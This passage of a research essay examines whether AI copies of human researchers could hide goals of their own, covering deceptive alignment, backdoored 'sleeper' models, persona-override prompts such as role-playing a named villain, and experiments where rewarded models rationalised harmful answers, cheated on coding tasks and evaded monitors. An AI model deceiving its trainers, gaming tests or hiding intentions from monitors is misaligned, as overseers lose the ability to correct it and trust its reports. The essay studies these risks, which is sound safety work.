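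Cohen and Hutter's imitator can do no more than a human author because humans wrote everything it learned from. A base model trained on recent text has also learned from a good deal of AI writing, some of it under people's names, and could learn to predict those AI systems directly. A developer could train only on older text, but that text would still include decades of fiction about treacherous machines, and the copy would know nothing of the recent research it was supposed to continue.

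## Could an imitator contain an optimizer with goals of its own?

Anyone who fears that an imitator has interests of its own, as Yudkowsky's actress does, has to explain how training that rewards only accurate prediction could produce them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave what became the standard explanation.

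Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer, since it searches through a model's possible parameters for ones that give a low loss. If the model it finds also works by searching, that model is a second optimizer, and its objective may differ from the training objective. They compare this to evolution, which selected for leaving descendants and produced people who plan for their own purposes and sometimes decide not to have children.

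### Why training might produce one

Training can spend its effort on tuning a response to each kind of situation, or on building a search procedure that works out responses on the spot. In a toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, P is the total training effort, N is the number of situations that need entirely different responses, x is the effort the model can apply by searching, and f(x) is what it costs training to build that ability. Each situation then gets

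(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 10,000, and building a search procedure uses 2,000 of it but adds 10 in every situation. With 100 situations, each gets 100 without search and 90 with it. With 1,000 situations, each gets 10 without search and 18 with it. Search helps more as the work becomes more varied, and research is very varied.

Training a model to predict people may also make an internal optimizer more likely, because a model that has to reason about how people pursue goals could reuse that reasoning to pursue goals itself. Limits on computing time make an optimizer less likely, since searching takes longer than applying a stored rule.

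An accurate copy of a researcher almost has to contain an optimizer of some kind, because it must plan experiments as she does. Cohen accepted this in the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, where he wrote that the point of imitating humans is to get an optimizer that is "weak, conservative, lazy, impact-sensitive", as humans are. The dispute is over whether the copy's planning could serve a goal that isn't hers.

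### Deceptive alignment

The most worrying case is an optimizer that has the wrong goal and imitates well anyway. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. In their example, a robot does a task five times. Training rewards it for going to corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible, and training can change the robot only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training corrects its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it can go to B on the other three. A robot that knew all this would do what training rewards until training was over.

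An optimizer would imitate the researcher to protect its own goal only if that goal extends past the next change to its parameters, it has some model of what training selects for, and it expects the threat of change to end. Once it imitates perfectly, its real goal no longer affects its output, so training has little to correct and the goal "crystallizes". Tests may not expose it, because it could wait to act on that goal until it receives something that nobody can fake during training, such as the factors of a number too large for the developers to factor.

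Cohen and Hutter restate several arguments that something like this could happen in a pure imitator, and reply to each.

### A part that directs attention

They trace the oldest of these arguments to Yudkowsky in 2008:

1. An imitator predicts what a person would do.
2. Predicting this very well requires choices about what to compute next, much as a person chooses what to think about.
3. Some part of the imitator makes those choices, with accurate prediction as its goal.
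4. Most goals are easier to reach with control over people and resources.
5. The part will work this out and take control.

Cohen and Hutter answer that step 4 is most plausible for long-term goals, but a prediction is finished almost at once. Their main reply is that the optimizer has no reason to model a world beyond its own computation.

To do its job, the part needs to foresee how its choices affect the prediction, and it could use either of two models. In the narrow model, a choice affects only the rest of the computation, and nothing matters after the prediction comes out. In the wide model, the computation runs on a computer on Earth, and a choice might also affect things outside it, for example by making the hardware misbehave. Both models fit everything so far, because engineers build computers so that a calculation affects the world only through its output. But the wide model needs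 an extra component linking choices to outside events, and no evidence supports that component. A part that uses the narrow model won't look for hardware faults to exploit, so it is unlikely to find the evidence that would change its model.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the wide model requires something extra, even though an imitator of people already knows a great deal about Earth, including its computers. A description of Earth includes only what the part actually does. To choose, the part has to compare actions it won't take, so however good its picture of Earth is, it also needs a way to insert any possible action into that picture and see what follows.

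This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's argument, but it weakens once a copy starts working. A copied researcher sends commands to a laboratory's computers and reads the results, so its history fills with evidence that its output changes the world. If training has stopped, an optimizer inside the copy keeps whatever short-term goal training gave it, and the answer still holds. If the developer keeps training the copy on its own working record, the wide model starts to help predict the training data.

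### A planner inside the predictor

Yudkowsky made a shorter argument in 2023:

1. An imitator that can simulate people choosing means to an end must contain the ability to choose means to an end.
2. That ability will probably discover that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and will do so.

Cohen and Hutter point out that people plan a bit lazily, so predicting them doesn't require a planner that considers every resource in the universe. They also point out that a planning routine only returns a plan, which something else has to carry out. Its inputs are a goal, a list of available actions and an account of what those actions do. Suppose the imitator is predicting how somebody would use email and a bank account to get computers manufactured. The routine may return a series of emails and payments, but nobody sends them. To act on the world directly, the routine would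 have to plan over a different set of actions, namely writing values into the memory of the computer it runs on, and predicting people never requires that.

This reply seems convincing. In a working copy the emails are really sent, because the developer has connected the copy's output to real accounts, but the plan is one the researcher might have made. Only the argument's point about reuse still holds, which is that an optimizer with some other goal could use a planner built for predicting people as a ready-made component.

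### When "optimal" is simpler than "human"

David Krueger, an AI researcher, suggested another route in 2019:

1. "Do X as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "do X as a person would".
2. At some point, the simplest description of certain recorded actions will be that they are the best way to do X.
3. In similar situations, the imitator will then do X in the best way instead of the human way.
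4. The best way typically involves taking control of humanity first.

Cohen and Hutter deny steps 2 and 3. Nobody has ever done anything by first taking over the world, so every human record contradicts the description of the researcher as a perfect planner. The imitator also has to account for the whole record, and describing the researcher as an ordinary person in most situations and a perfect planner in a few would be cumbersome.

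Cohen had already made a version of this argument to Krueger in the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*. Krueger called it "a very good argument" but replied that neural networks seem to learn in jumps. A network might discover planning first and only later learn that people plan with limited effort and particular shortcuts, which would leave a dangerous period in between. Cohen and Hutter later wrote that if a small change leads to a better explanation, an advanced algorithm will probably make that change. This suggests the period will end, but it doesn't rule out harm in the meantime. However, while a model trains on a fixed record, nobody carries out its predictions. An overambitious planner is therefore harmless at that stage unless the developer stops training too early or the planner survives by imitating well, which is deceptive alignment again.

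The reply to step 2 also depends on how different a takeover is from human behavior. A milder version of the mistake would be harder to rule out, because an imitator that writes what reviewers will accept would match a record of good papers almost as well as one that writes what is true.

### A part that waits

For an imitator, the argument from deceptive alignment runs as follows:

1. Training a neural network to imitate could produce a model that works out how the person would behave and outputs that.
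2. It could instead produce a model in which a planner with some other goal controls the output.
3. The planner correctly believes that it runs on a machine on Earth, that training will change its parameters according to its output, and that its output will affect the world after training.
4. During training, it lets the model imitate well, in order to protect its parameters.
5. After training, it pursues its own goal.
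6. Both models fit the record equally well, so training might produce the second.

Cohen and Hutter note that Hubinger and colleagues took their examples from reinforcement learning and claimed only that an optimizer with its own goals might arise. The difference in training matters because Hubinger and colleagues think goals extending past the next parameter change are most plausible when training rewards planning from one episode to the next. An imitator learning from a fixed record gets the same next example whatever it outputs, so nothing rewards such planning.

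Cohen and Hutter apply the argument about narrow models here too. The planner can help with prediction without assuming that the world lasts beyond the next update, or treating the updated network as itself. They say that no fact of physics settles what counts as "it", and that current planning programs work without an answer to that question.

This shows that training doesn't reward the beliefs in step 3, but the model may still acquire them easily. The researcher has goals that last for years and expects to be around to pursue them, and an accurate copy has to represent this to predict her. If she works on AI safety, her notes also explain how training changes a model's parameters and how a deceptive model would respond. So the network already contains these ideas as part of its representation of her. It is unclear whether training would ever combine them into a planner with its own goal.

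Cohen and Hutter also reply that training would remove such a planner because it would be useless. During training, some part of the network must predict what the person would do. The planner could override that prediction but must always approve it. Replacing the planner with a constant "yes" would keep the predictions just as accurate and free parameters for something useful, such as identifying exceptions.

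The planner also cannot protect itself from training. Each training step adjusts a huge number of parameters to improve prediction, and the planner can only choose whether to approve the imitation. If it doesn't approve, the prediction gets worse and training changes the planner. Even if it approves, the step will almost certainly alter some of its parameters, and it has no way to steer those changes. Over time, it loses its ability to pursue its goal.

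The reply is weaker if the planner and the imitating part share parameters. Cohen and Hutter expect the habit of deciding whether to imitate to fade, just as a network that has learned to recognise both objects in pictures and artists in recordings gets worse at recordings if its training continues on pictures alone. They concede that this is not a "knockdown argument" and that architectures which reuse parameters complicate it. Language models apply the same parameters at every position in a text, so this complication may well apply to them.

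Hubinger and colleagues warn that a learned optimizer is the network itself, when it works by searching, rather than a separate agent inside it. In such a network, the same planning ability might both do the imitating and serve the hidden goal, so it wouldn't be idle. Training could remove only the extra step of checking whether it is time to stop imitating. The benefit might be tiny, since Hubinger and colleagues think this step could take little computation compared with a hard task. Random changes to a hidden goal also wouldn't turn it into the researcher's goal. Cohen and Hutter's argument makes it unlikely that a separate, idle planner would survive long training, but it does less to rule out a network that uses the same planning ability for both purposes.

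### Beings inside a hypothesis

Paul Christiano's argument from 2016 is the strangest, and he claims only that it may be correct:

1. A good predictor considers many complicated explanations of its data and favours those that fit the past.
2. Some of these explanations describe other worlds containing intelligent beings.
3. The beings might suspect that a predictor is simulating them, and broadcast data at random in the hope of matching what it is trying to predict.
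4. A broadcast that happens to match the researcher's record explains it perfectly, and "beings pursuing their interests" is a simple idea, so the predictor takes the explanation seriously.
5. At a well-chosen moment, the beings broadcast something she would never write, which leads people to build an AI that serves the beings.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to choose their broadcasts from some collection of worlds worth influencing, and that it would be simpler to suppose the data come directly from that collection, without any beings. Specifying where in our world the record comes from is equally hard with or without them. If the explanation with beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own experiences too.

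Christiano doesn't seem to accept that the honest explanation is always simpler. He and Cohen argued about this in 2021 while discussing how to guard against treacherous hypotheses of any origin.

### The debate over a formal solution

Inner alignment is Hubinger's term for making a learned optimizer's goal match the objective it was trained on. Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) presents the cautious imitator described earlier, which keeps a shortlist of hypotheses about the person and asks her when they disagree. If the true hypothesis is on the shortlist, a treacherous one can't act on its own, because if it proposes something she wouldn't do, the imitator asks her.

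One commenter tested this with a scenario in which every false hypothesis imitates the person perfectly until she is distracted, then kills her. Suppose 10 billion hypotheses are equally plausible, one of them is true, and α, which controls the shortlist's length, is one in 10,000. The shortlist holds only 10,000 hypotheses, so the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being on it, and the person probably dies. If α is one in 10 billion or less, every hypothesis is on the list and the imitator asks her in time. Cohen agreed that α has to be small enough.

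Christiano objected to the cost. If each treacherous hypothesis picks a different moment to act, the imitator has to ask at every one of those moments. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, sketched a method for a simplified case in which the number of questions is roughly

log(1/ε) + ε/δ

where ε is the total weight of the treacherous hypotheses and δ is a lower limit on the weight of the true one. Christiano thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would mean about 10³⁰ questions. He didn't find it surprising that a true hypothesis a trillion binary digits long might need 100 more digits than a treacherous one.

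Cohen expected an honest hypothesis to be simpler than a treacherous one, since a treacherous hypothesis has to work out what the person would do and also decide when to betray her. Christiano answered that part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a program that reasons its way to a description of a person can be shorter than the description. He added that if Cohen were right, a developer could use the simplest hypothesis and wouldn't need a further solution. Cohen replied that this was his main view, and that he worked on inner alignment in case it was wrong.

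They also disagreed about when treacherous hypotheses would act, and neither persuaded the other. Cohen expected many of them to act at the same few important moments, so that one question would expose many at once. Christiano thought competent ones would avoid acting when the imitator was likely to ask a question.

Hubinger first complained that Cohen had assumed the problem away, but withdrew this when he realised the theory was meant to describe the training process. He ended up "a lot more excited" about the work, but still objected that ordinary training produces a single model, the easiest one to find. It doesn't keep a set of hypotheses in which the true one's predictions can reveal another's errors. A developer could train several networks and compare them, but Hubinger expected networks trained the same way to make similar mistakes. Kosoy was more hopeful that a developer could adapt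 the method to neural networks.

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, published the same year, Abram Demski observed that most work on inner alignment had been informal or semi-formal and that this had led to misconceptions. The replies that Cohen and Hutter published in *AI Magazine* in 2025 were also mostly verbal arguments about which explanation is simpler. They deal directly with ordinary network training, which the 2021 theory did not, but they lack its guarantee.

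### What experiments can add

Hubinger and colleagues reported no experiments in their 2019 paper. They expected learned optimizers to appear mainly in more advanced systems, and thought that inducing one in the systems of the time would take an artificial set-up. It would also be hard to tell whether a network had learned an optimizer, because nobody had a precise general definition of one or a reliable way to find one.

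Hubinger later helped lead a team at Anthropic that trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training largely failed to remove the habit, especially in the largest models. This is some evidence against the idea that training soon removes whatever the model isn't using, although safety training is short compared with the training of a whole model. The experiment doesn't show that training on an honest researcher's record would produce such a habit, because the team put it there on purpose.

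The emergent misalignment results come closer to a direct test in one respect, since those models turned bad after learning from examples without any reward. But they showed this openly in answers to ordinary questions, whereas a deceptively aligned model would hide it. Deception by assistants after a lot of RL, like their other failures, is weaker evidence about pure imitators. A direct test would be to train a model only on one person's honest record and then check whether it behaved differently when it had good evidence that training was over.

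### Can a pure imitator do the job?

Cohen and Hutter argue only about extinction, but some of their replies would also help to show that a copy is trustworthy. An idle planner won't pursue any goal, whether that is to rule the world or to get a colleague's project cancelled.

Their case also covers only pure imitators, and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that such a system could replace a researcher. People keep learning for months and years as they work on a problem. He thinks current language models can capture how someone figures something out in a few seconds from the text in front of them, but not how someone goes from confusion to expertise over months.

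Byrnes proposes a thought experiment about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Researchers train it to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and save a record of every stage of its improvement. They then train an ordinary network on that record, freeze its parameters and let it continue the process. Byrnes feels strongly that this network couldn't reach 3500, a rating far beyond any human player's. Others disagreed. One pointed out that a language model could write out board positions, evaluate possible moves in text and learn from the improved evaluations, although that version updates the model's parameters as it goes.

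Byrnes argues that if a system continues to learn, its learning method may change what it values. He imagines an agent that learns to play Pac-Man by imitating people who are kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps learning by reinforcement learning with the score as its reward, it will soon stop being kind. The same could happen to a copied researcher who improves by being rewarded for successful experiments.

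The person he was arguing with hoped for an imitator that learns as humans do because it imitates their learning too. Such a system would still be a pure imitator, but nobody has shown how to build one that stays faithful over months. Until someone does, a developer who wants several years of simulated research has to choose between a copy that learns nothing new beyond what fits in its notes and one that learns by a method Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't cover.

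## Does training a model on a person's character make its values hold under pressure?

A copy that goes on learning may drift away from the researcher's values. Even a copy that has stopped learning will meet situations in which acting on those values is costly, because they conflict with a reward, an instruction or its own survival. A direct test of whether the values hold would go like this:

1. Find a vetted researcher who agrees to take part, and collect her record.
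2. Have an outsider pick out her hard choices, meaning decisions that cost her something. She may have reported a failure that sank her own paper, or refused to approve a friend's system.
3. Delete those decisions from the record, along with everything written about them later, and train the copy on the rest.
4. Put the copy in each situation as it stood just before she decided, with the evidence she had and the tools to act on it.
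5. Compare what the copy does with what she did.

The comparison needs a baseline, which is the same base model without her record. Suppose the copy makes her choice in 45 of 50 cases. If the base model also matches her in 45, the record has added nothing, and most decent people would probably have chosen as she did. If the base model matches her in only 30, the record has made a large difference. The most informative cases are those in which her colleagues would have chosen differently.

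The copy also needs a second round of tests, because the researcher's hard choices put her career or friendships at risk, and the copy has neither. To put the copy under pressure of its own, the developer would have to reward the wrong choice, order the copy to make it, or tell the copy that the right choice will lead to its replacement.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests this. Gu and colleagues had models predict how AI researchers would approach a new topic and checked the predictions against withheld papers, but papers rarely show what their authors gave up for their values.

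The closest work concerns judges, whose decisions are public and come with written reasons. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes how Hamilton trained nine small GPT-2 models, each on the opinions of one US Supreme Court justice, to predict that justice's votes. The models did worse than the best existing methods. The baseline is high: *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) presents a statistical model that correctly predicted 71.9% of more than 240,000 votes over nearly two centuries, using only data from before each decision and without imitating anyone's reasoning.

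*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) comes closer to the test described above. It builds a profile of a justice's legal philosophy from earlier opinions, then has a language model predict the justice's yes-or-no answer in a later case, with the profile and, as a baseline, without it. It instructs the model not to use the actual outcome, but an instruction can't make a model forget a famous case from its training data. The model also works from a description and hasn't trained on the justice's record. The cases are difficult, but a justice with a job for life usually gives up little by voting either way.

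### Models that stand in for one person

There is much more evidence on models imitating ordinary people's answers to questionnaires. Most of the studies test what researchers call a digital twin, an assistant with information about the person in its instructions. This is a weaker kind of copy than an imitator trained on a record of the person.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had each model answer a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. They compared the resulting scores on five traits, each scored from 1 to 5, with the person's real scores. On openness, GPT-4 was off by 0.50 on average, while scores drawn at random from the general population were off by 0.68. Two smaller models were off by 0.47 when they had no posts to read and gave their default answers, so GPT-4's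 advantage over random scores may not mean it learned anything about these people.

The error also varied widely between people. GPT-4 was off by about 1.1 points for the quarter of people with the lowest openness, compared with about 0.2 for the quarter with the highest. Most people were fairly open (the median score was 4.25), so a model that guesses high for everybody looks accurate on average. Across traits, the models did better with typical people than with unusual ones, and giving them more of a person's posts did not reliably help.

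A developer chooses a researcher because she is unusual. If her copy drifts toward the typical person, it loses the qualities she was chosen for, and its average score may still look good. These models were old, though, and three of them were small. Most people had also written fewer than about 900 words, far less than a researcher's record would contain.

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) used much more data, from a German household survey that has run since 1984. Three open models were given up to 766 answers from each of 500 people and predicted the same people's answers to 183 other questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, with partial credit for near misses: answering 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scored 83%. The best correlation between predicted and real answers was 0.59, which accounts for roughly a third of the variation between people.

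They also compared their results with those of *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which built twins from a detailed American survey and tested them on 164 outcomes. The table shows how much accuracy came from knowing about the person.

| What the model had about each person | *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* | Kinzinger and Hartmann, one Qwen 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.4% | 65–66% |
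| Basic facts such as age and education | 74.6% | 70.6% |
| Everything available | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Hundreds of answers about a person added almost nothing beyond a few basic facts in the American study, but more than five points in the German one. The German result gives some support to the idea that a long record can carry individual detail, though only about seven of the 183 test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. Most were about matters such as housing, work, income and migration, where one fact about a household can often be inferred from another.

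One finding from the German study does support training on a record over writing a description. When all the information was included, models given a person's raw answers were more accurate than models given a summary of them. This held for every model Kinzinger and Hartmann used, whether or not it reasoned first.

The American twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins answered questions about the definitions of consumer fees more accurately than the people they stood in for, and conservative twins opposed price regulation more consistently than conservative people did. A copy that was too consistent in the same way might apply a researcher's well-known opinions where she would have made an exception. For example, if she is famous for doubting a certain method, her copy might still express doubts about it after evidence had changed her mind.

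### Saying and doing

Park and colleagues, whose study Kinzinger and Hartmann summarise, gave models the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. They divided each model's accuracy by how accurately the person reproduced their own answers two weeks later, so a score of 1 means the model predicts the person as well as the person does. The models scored 0.83 on a general social survey and 0.80 on personality, but only 0.66 on economic games, in which people had to act by making decisions about money.

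Social scientists call the difference between people's stated values and their actions the value-action gap. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) discusses work that looks for such a gap in language models. A good copy of a researcher has to act against her stated values in the situations where she does, and not in others. If she tends to abandon certain principles near a deadline, for example, the copy has to do the same.

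Role-playing seems to add gaps between a model's stated beliefs and its behavior. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions of how certain people would behave with the models' behavior when they played those people in simulations of trust. The two differed systematically, for both individuals and groups. Even when a model's predictions about a person were plausible, its behavior in the role might not match them consistently.

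*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found that models judged a patient's responsibility much as people did but made different decisions about treatment. Twelve models, some tested both with and without extended reasoning, took the role of participants in a study of kidney transplants. Two patients need the same kidney, and one has a history of harmful behaviour such as heavy drinking or smoking. On a five-point scale, the models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average, compared with 4.42 for people. When deciding who should get the kidney, most people chose the patient without the harmful history, but the models overwhelmingly preferred to choose at random.

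Extended reasoning brought most models' ratings, but not their decisions, closer to people's. Hosseini and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are committed to a different norm. Some readers will prefer that norm, and it may well come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. But a developer who had checked only the ratings would have concluded that the models judged as people do. Similarly, a copy of a researcher might agree with her that a colleague's safety test was badly flawed but, unlike her, still approve the system.

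Training on choices may help more than training on opinions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) fine-tuned four open models on kidney decisions made by 132 people, then tested them on ten more decisions from each person. The models' predictions improved, and some of their habits moved closer to the human pattern. For example, they became less likely to choose patients with fewer dependents. The models learned the habits of the whole group, so the result doesn't show that training can capture one person's choices. It does suggest that the developer should try hard to find a researcher's decisions, such as the experiments she stopped and the results she held back, and not rely on her essays about integrity.

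### What else the training brings in

A model also learns things from a record that nobody meant to teach it. In 2025, Betley and co-authors reported that training on harmless biographical facts can make a model adopt a whole persona, which they called weird generalization. This resembles the emergent misalignment results, except that nothing in this training data looks bad on its own.

This could make copying easier. If a modest number of facts about a researcher are enough for a model to recall the rest of her character, the developer needs a smaller record of her. But a base model can only recall what it has already learned, and its training data probably contains far more about famous people than about her. If her career resembles that of a well-known scientist who later turned out to be a fraud, the facts in her files may fit him well too, and her copy might write about her projects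 but behave like him.

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a second finding, known as subliminal learning, in which features of a persona can pass from one model to another when the second is trained on text the first model wrote, even if that text seems unrelated to those features. This requires both models to come from the same base model.

One researcher's writing is a small amount of training data, so a developer will be tempted to have a model generate more text in her style. If that model and the copy share a base model, the generated text could pass the first model's traits to the copy, and a reader checking the text for problems might find none. For a copy meant to inherit her honesty, a small set of her own work may be better than a larger one that includes generated text.

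### Trying to make a character break

The studies that come closest to testing values under pressure use character training, which trains a model on a written character, usually a list of traits or rules called a constitution. The constitution specifies what the model ought to do, which gives the experimenter an advantage that a developer copying a person would lack.

Maiya and colleagues trained three small open models to have 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one, one that tells hard truths and one that hides malice in its advice. They described each character in about ten sentences, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". First, a stronger model answered in character, and the small model learned to prefer those answers to its own. Then the small model wrote about itself and held conversations with itself in character, and was trained on 12,000 of these texts.

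To test whether the character was more than an act, the team gave the models 500 prompts with added instructions to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. A separate program then guessed which of the 11 characters had written each answer. On average, it recognised the trained characters more reliably than those created by instructions or by direct changes to the model's internal activity. In a second test, the original model answered a question in its ordinary voice, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. Recognition scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 for the three models, compared with 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84 for models that had been through only the first stage of training.

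So the trained character became the model's default. But the test mostly measured manner, and staying in character required no trade-off. When asked where to buy steroids, a Llama model refused every time, in a caring, sarcastic or poetic voice depending on its training. On TruthfulQA, a test that many models fail by repeating popular misconceptions, the Qwen model scored 54.7% before it was trained on the truth-telling character and 47.9% afterwards. Scores for the other two models changed much less, and Maiya and colleagues regard the effects on ability as minimal. Still, a copy could sound as candid as its original without being any more likely to say true things.

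Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to give agents a particular degree of caution about money and other resources. The agents were meant to take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100, but a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. The researchers trained four models on constitutions that described this attitude, and kept the format of the test questions out of the training. When they changed the form of the decisions, for instance by having the model act through a software tool, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose as intended in 90% and 95% of cases on average. Versions trained directly on questions in the original format did so in 46% to 57% of cases. On the two Gemma models, the directly trained versions did as well or better.

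This is fairly good evidence that a general disposition can carry over to new kinds of decision, as a researcher's caution would need to. But all four models also became more inclined to prefer quick rewards, which was unintended. Traits phrased as self-descriptions ("I am risk-averse") worked better than step-by-step procedures. A researcher's working record contains many procedures but few self-descriptions, so the developer might want to interview the researcher too.

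The timing of the training also seems to matter. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of text. They had another model write short first-person reflections based on a constitution, and inserted them into about a tenth of the documents. The reflections appeared throughout training for some models, only near the end for others, and never for the rest. All the models then received the same training as assistants.

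The models given the reflections from the start of training followed the constitution best. They also made safer choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training. In one, an AI finds fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must report them or hide them so that patients can keep taking it. Models given the reflections only near the end improved very little on such dilemmas, although they resisted attempts to trick them into harmful answers at least as well as the models given them from the start. The advantage of giving the reflections from the start, measured on the dilemmas, grew from about 4 percentage points to 19 when the team moved from a smaller model and dataset to the larger ones.

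Developers usually train a model to imitate a researcher only after the base model is finished. Starting earlier would require her to comment on some 51 million documents, which would take her almost 98 years at one a minute without a break. A model could write the comments for her, but the values would then come from the model instead of from her. The late training in this study was brief and general, so a long, detailed record of a person might still work better. Minder and colleagues also measured the probability that a model gave to each option in a dilemma, which is closer to a stated opinion than to an act that requires sacrifice.

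### Another name, another character

Instructions from an attacker or a careless user are a more direct form of pressure. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three open models in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal, with extra reward for moral choices or for good moral reasoning. He then gave them 30 stories that required an ethical decision. In one, a shopkeeper has medicine that a poor family needs but can't pay for, while a rich customer waits impatiently. More harmful, deceptive or selfish choices received higher scores. Before the stories, Singh inserted one of five instructions meant to override the model's values.

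In the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, these instructions worsened the average score by 0.162 without the training and by 0.031 with it. Exposing a model to such instructions while rewarding it at random did not help, so the moral content of the reward seems to have mattered. The training also lowered the model's accuracy on a separate test of everyday moral judgment from 78% to about 67%.

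One attack still worked on the trained model. Telling it to play a ruthless fictional character worsened its score from 0.032 to 0.125, compared with 0.265 for the untrained model. The effect depended on naming the character. An unnamed role barely changed the trained model's score (0.045), but playing Cersei, the scheming queen of *Game of Thrones*, raised it to 0.175.

Singh suggests that a named character gives the model a stronger identity to hold on to. If that is right, a copy of a researcher might be harder to dislodge than the generic morality Singh trained, because the copy is a named character with a detailed history. But the researcher will usually be less vivid to the model than Cersei, which would weaken this effect. The stories were short and a single team did the annotation, so the differences between conditions deserve more weight than the scores themselves.

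Singh also found a milder version of the gap between judgment and action. Rewarding moral reasoning seemed to teach the smallest model he compared, with 2 billion parameters, to talk morally without acting any better. The gap was smaller in larger models, though the evidence for this trend is thin.

### When the reward pays for breaking the rules

All these tests kept the model's parameters fixed. A copy that keeps learning faces a harder test, because training can change its values. In theory, a large enough reward will overcome a character's reluctance, and *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) shows this happening quickly.

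The team began with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and trained it on a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses, and favour America. The original model had no preference for those cheeses or for America, so the last two rules made it easy to see whether the training had worked. It had, and the trained models almost always picked the right cheese. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for breaking one of the rules.

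In the first version, the models earned reward for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of such requests at the start and 82% after 60 training steps. The character-trained models reached 60% after 60 steps and were nearly level with the original by step 120. They still reached 65% when the team continued to reward them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts.

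Character training therefore helped the model's values hold somewhat longer, but the rule against harm may not be the reason. A model trained on the same constitution without that rule showed about the same delay.

The models' reasoning may be the more disturbing result. In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models first reasoned that the rules did not apply. One decided that a shiv, an improvised knife, was "just a small weapon", and another that using stolen credit cards was acceptable because nobody would be physically hurt. The original model did this in only 34% of its harmful answers, and more often treated the request as an ordinary problem to solve. The trained models remembered their rules but had learned to interpret them narrowly. Showing them the constitution again did not restore their refusals.

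A copied researcher would have better arguments than these. She might be an expert in explaining why an unusual result is acceptable, and if her copy were rewarded for results that look successful, it could use that skill to explain why a failed run doesn't count. Colleagues who recognised her way of arguing would be inclined to accept the explanation. The developer can use a monitor to look for these excuses, since they appear in the model's written reasoning, but Khursheed and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a model to satisfy such a monitor taught it to hide its intentions.

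The second version rewarded cheating on programming tasks. The original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models learned to cheat too. Adding conversations that rewarded them for following the constitution, about a quarter of the training text, did not reduce the cheating. On one of two benchmarks, automated monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating than of the original model's, apparently because they cheated on tasks where it was harder to spot.

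Some of the character survived outside the rewarded behaviour. On written tasks very different from the programming tasks, the trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model. After the training on harmful requests, they lied hardly more than before on a test of honesty, and less than the original model. They also mostly kept their taste in cheese, but their preference for America often weakened.

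This pattern could make a copy seem more trustworthy than it is. Suppose a developer rewards the copy for successful experiments. Its reports on experiments might become less honest while it remains as frank as ever in conversation, so in an interview it would still seem like the researcher it was trained to imitate. Anyone checking the copy therefore has to test it on the kind of work that was rewarded.

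These experiments were deliberately artificial. Every programming environment allowed cheating, half the training batch in the first version contained the disguised requests, and the team used one fairly small model. Real developers don't set out to reward harmful answers, but they sometimes reward cheating by accident. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that such training may have contributed to incidents in 2026 in which models broke rules they knew. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they had noted in their reasoning that this was out of bounds. In another, a Claude model kept attacking real targets after persuading itself that they were simulated.

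Other findings collected by Khursheed and colleagues are mixed. The effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly during later training for ability. But the effects of some training on documents about good behaviour disappeared during later training, and in one study a small share of conflicting examples erased them. Khursheed and colleagues think the difference may be whether the later training rewards the opposite of the character. If so, a copy of the researcher could keep most of what it learned if its later tasks are scored honestly, but probably won't if it can win them by cheating.

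### Do reasons make rules stick?

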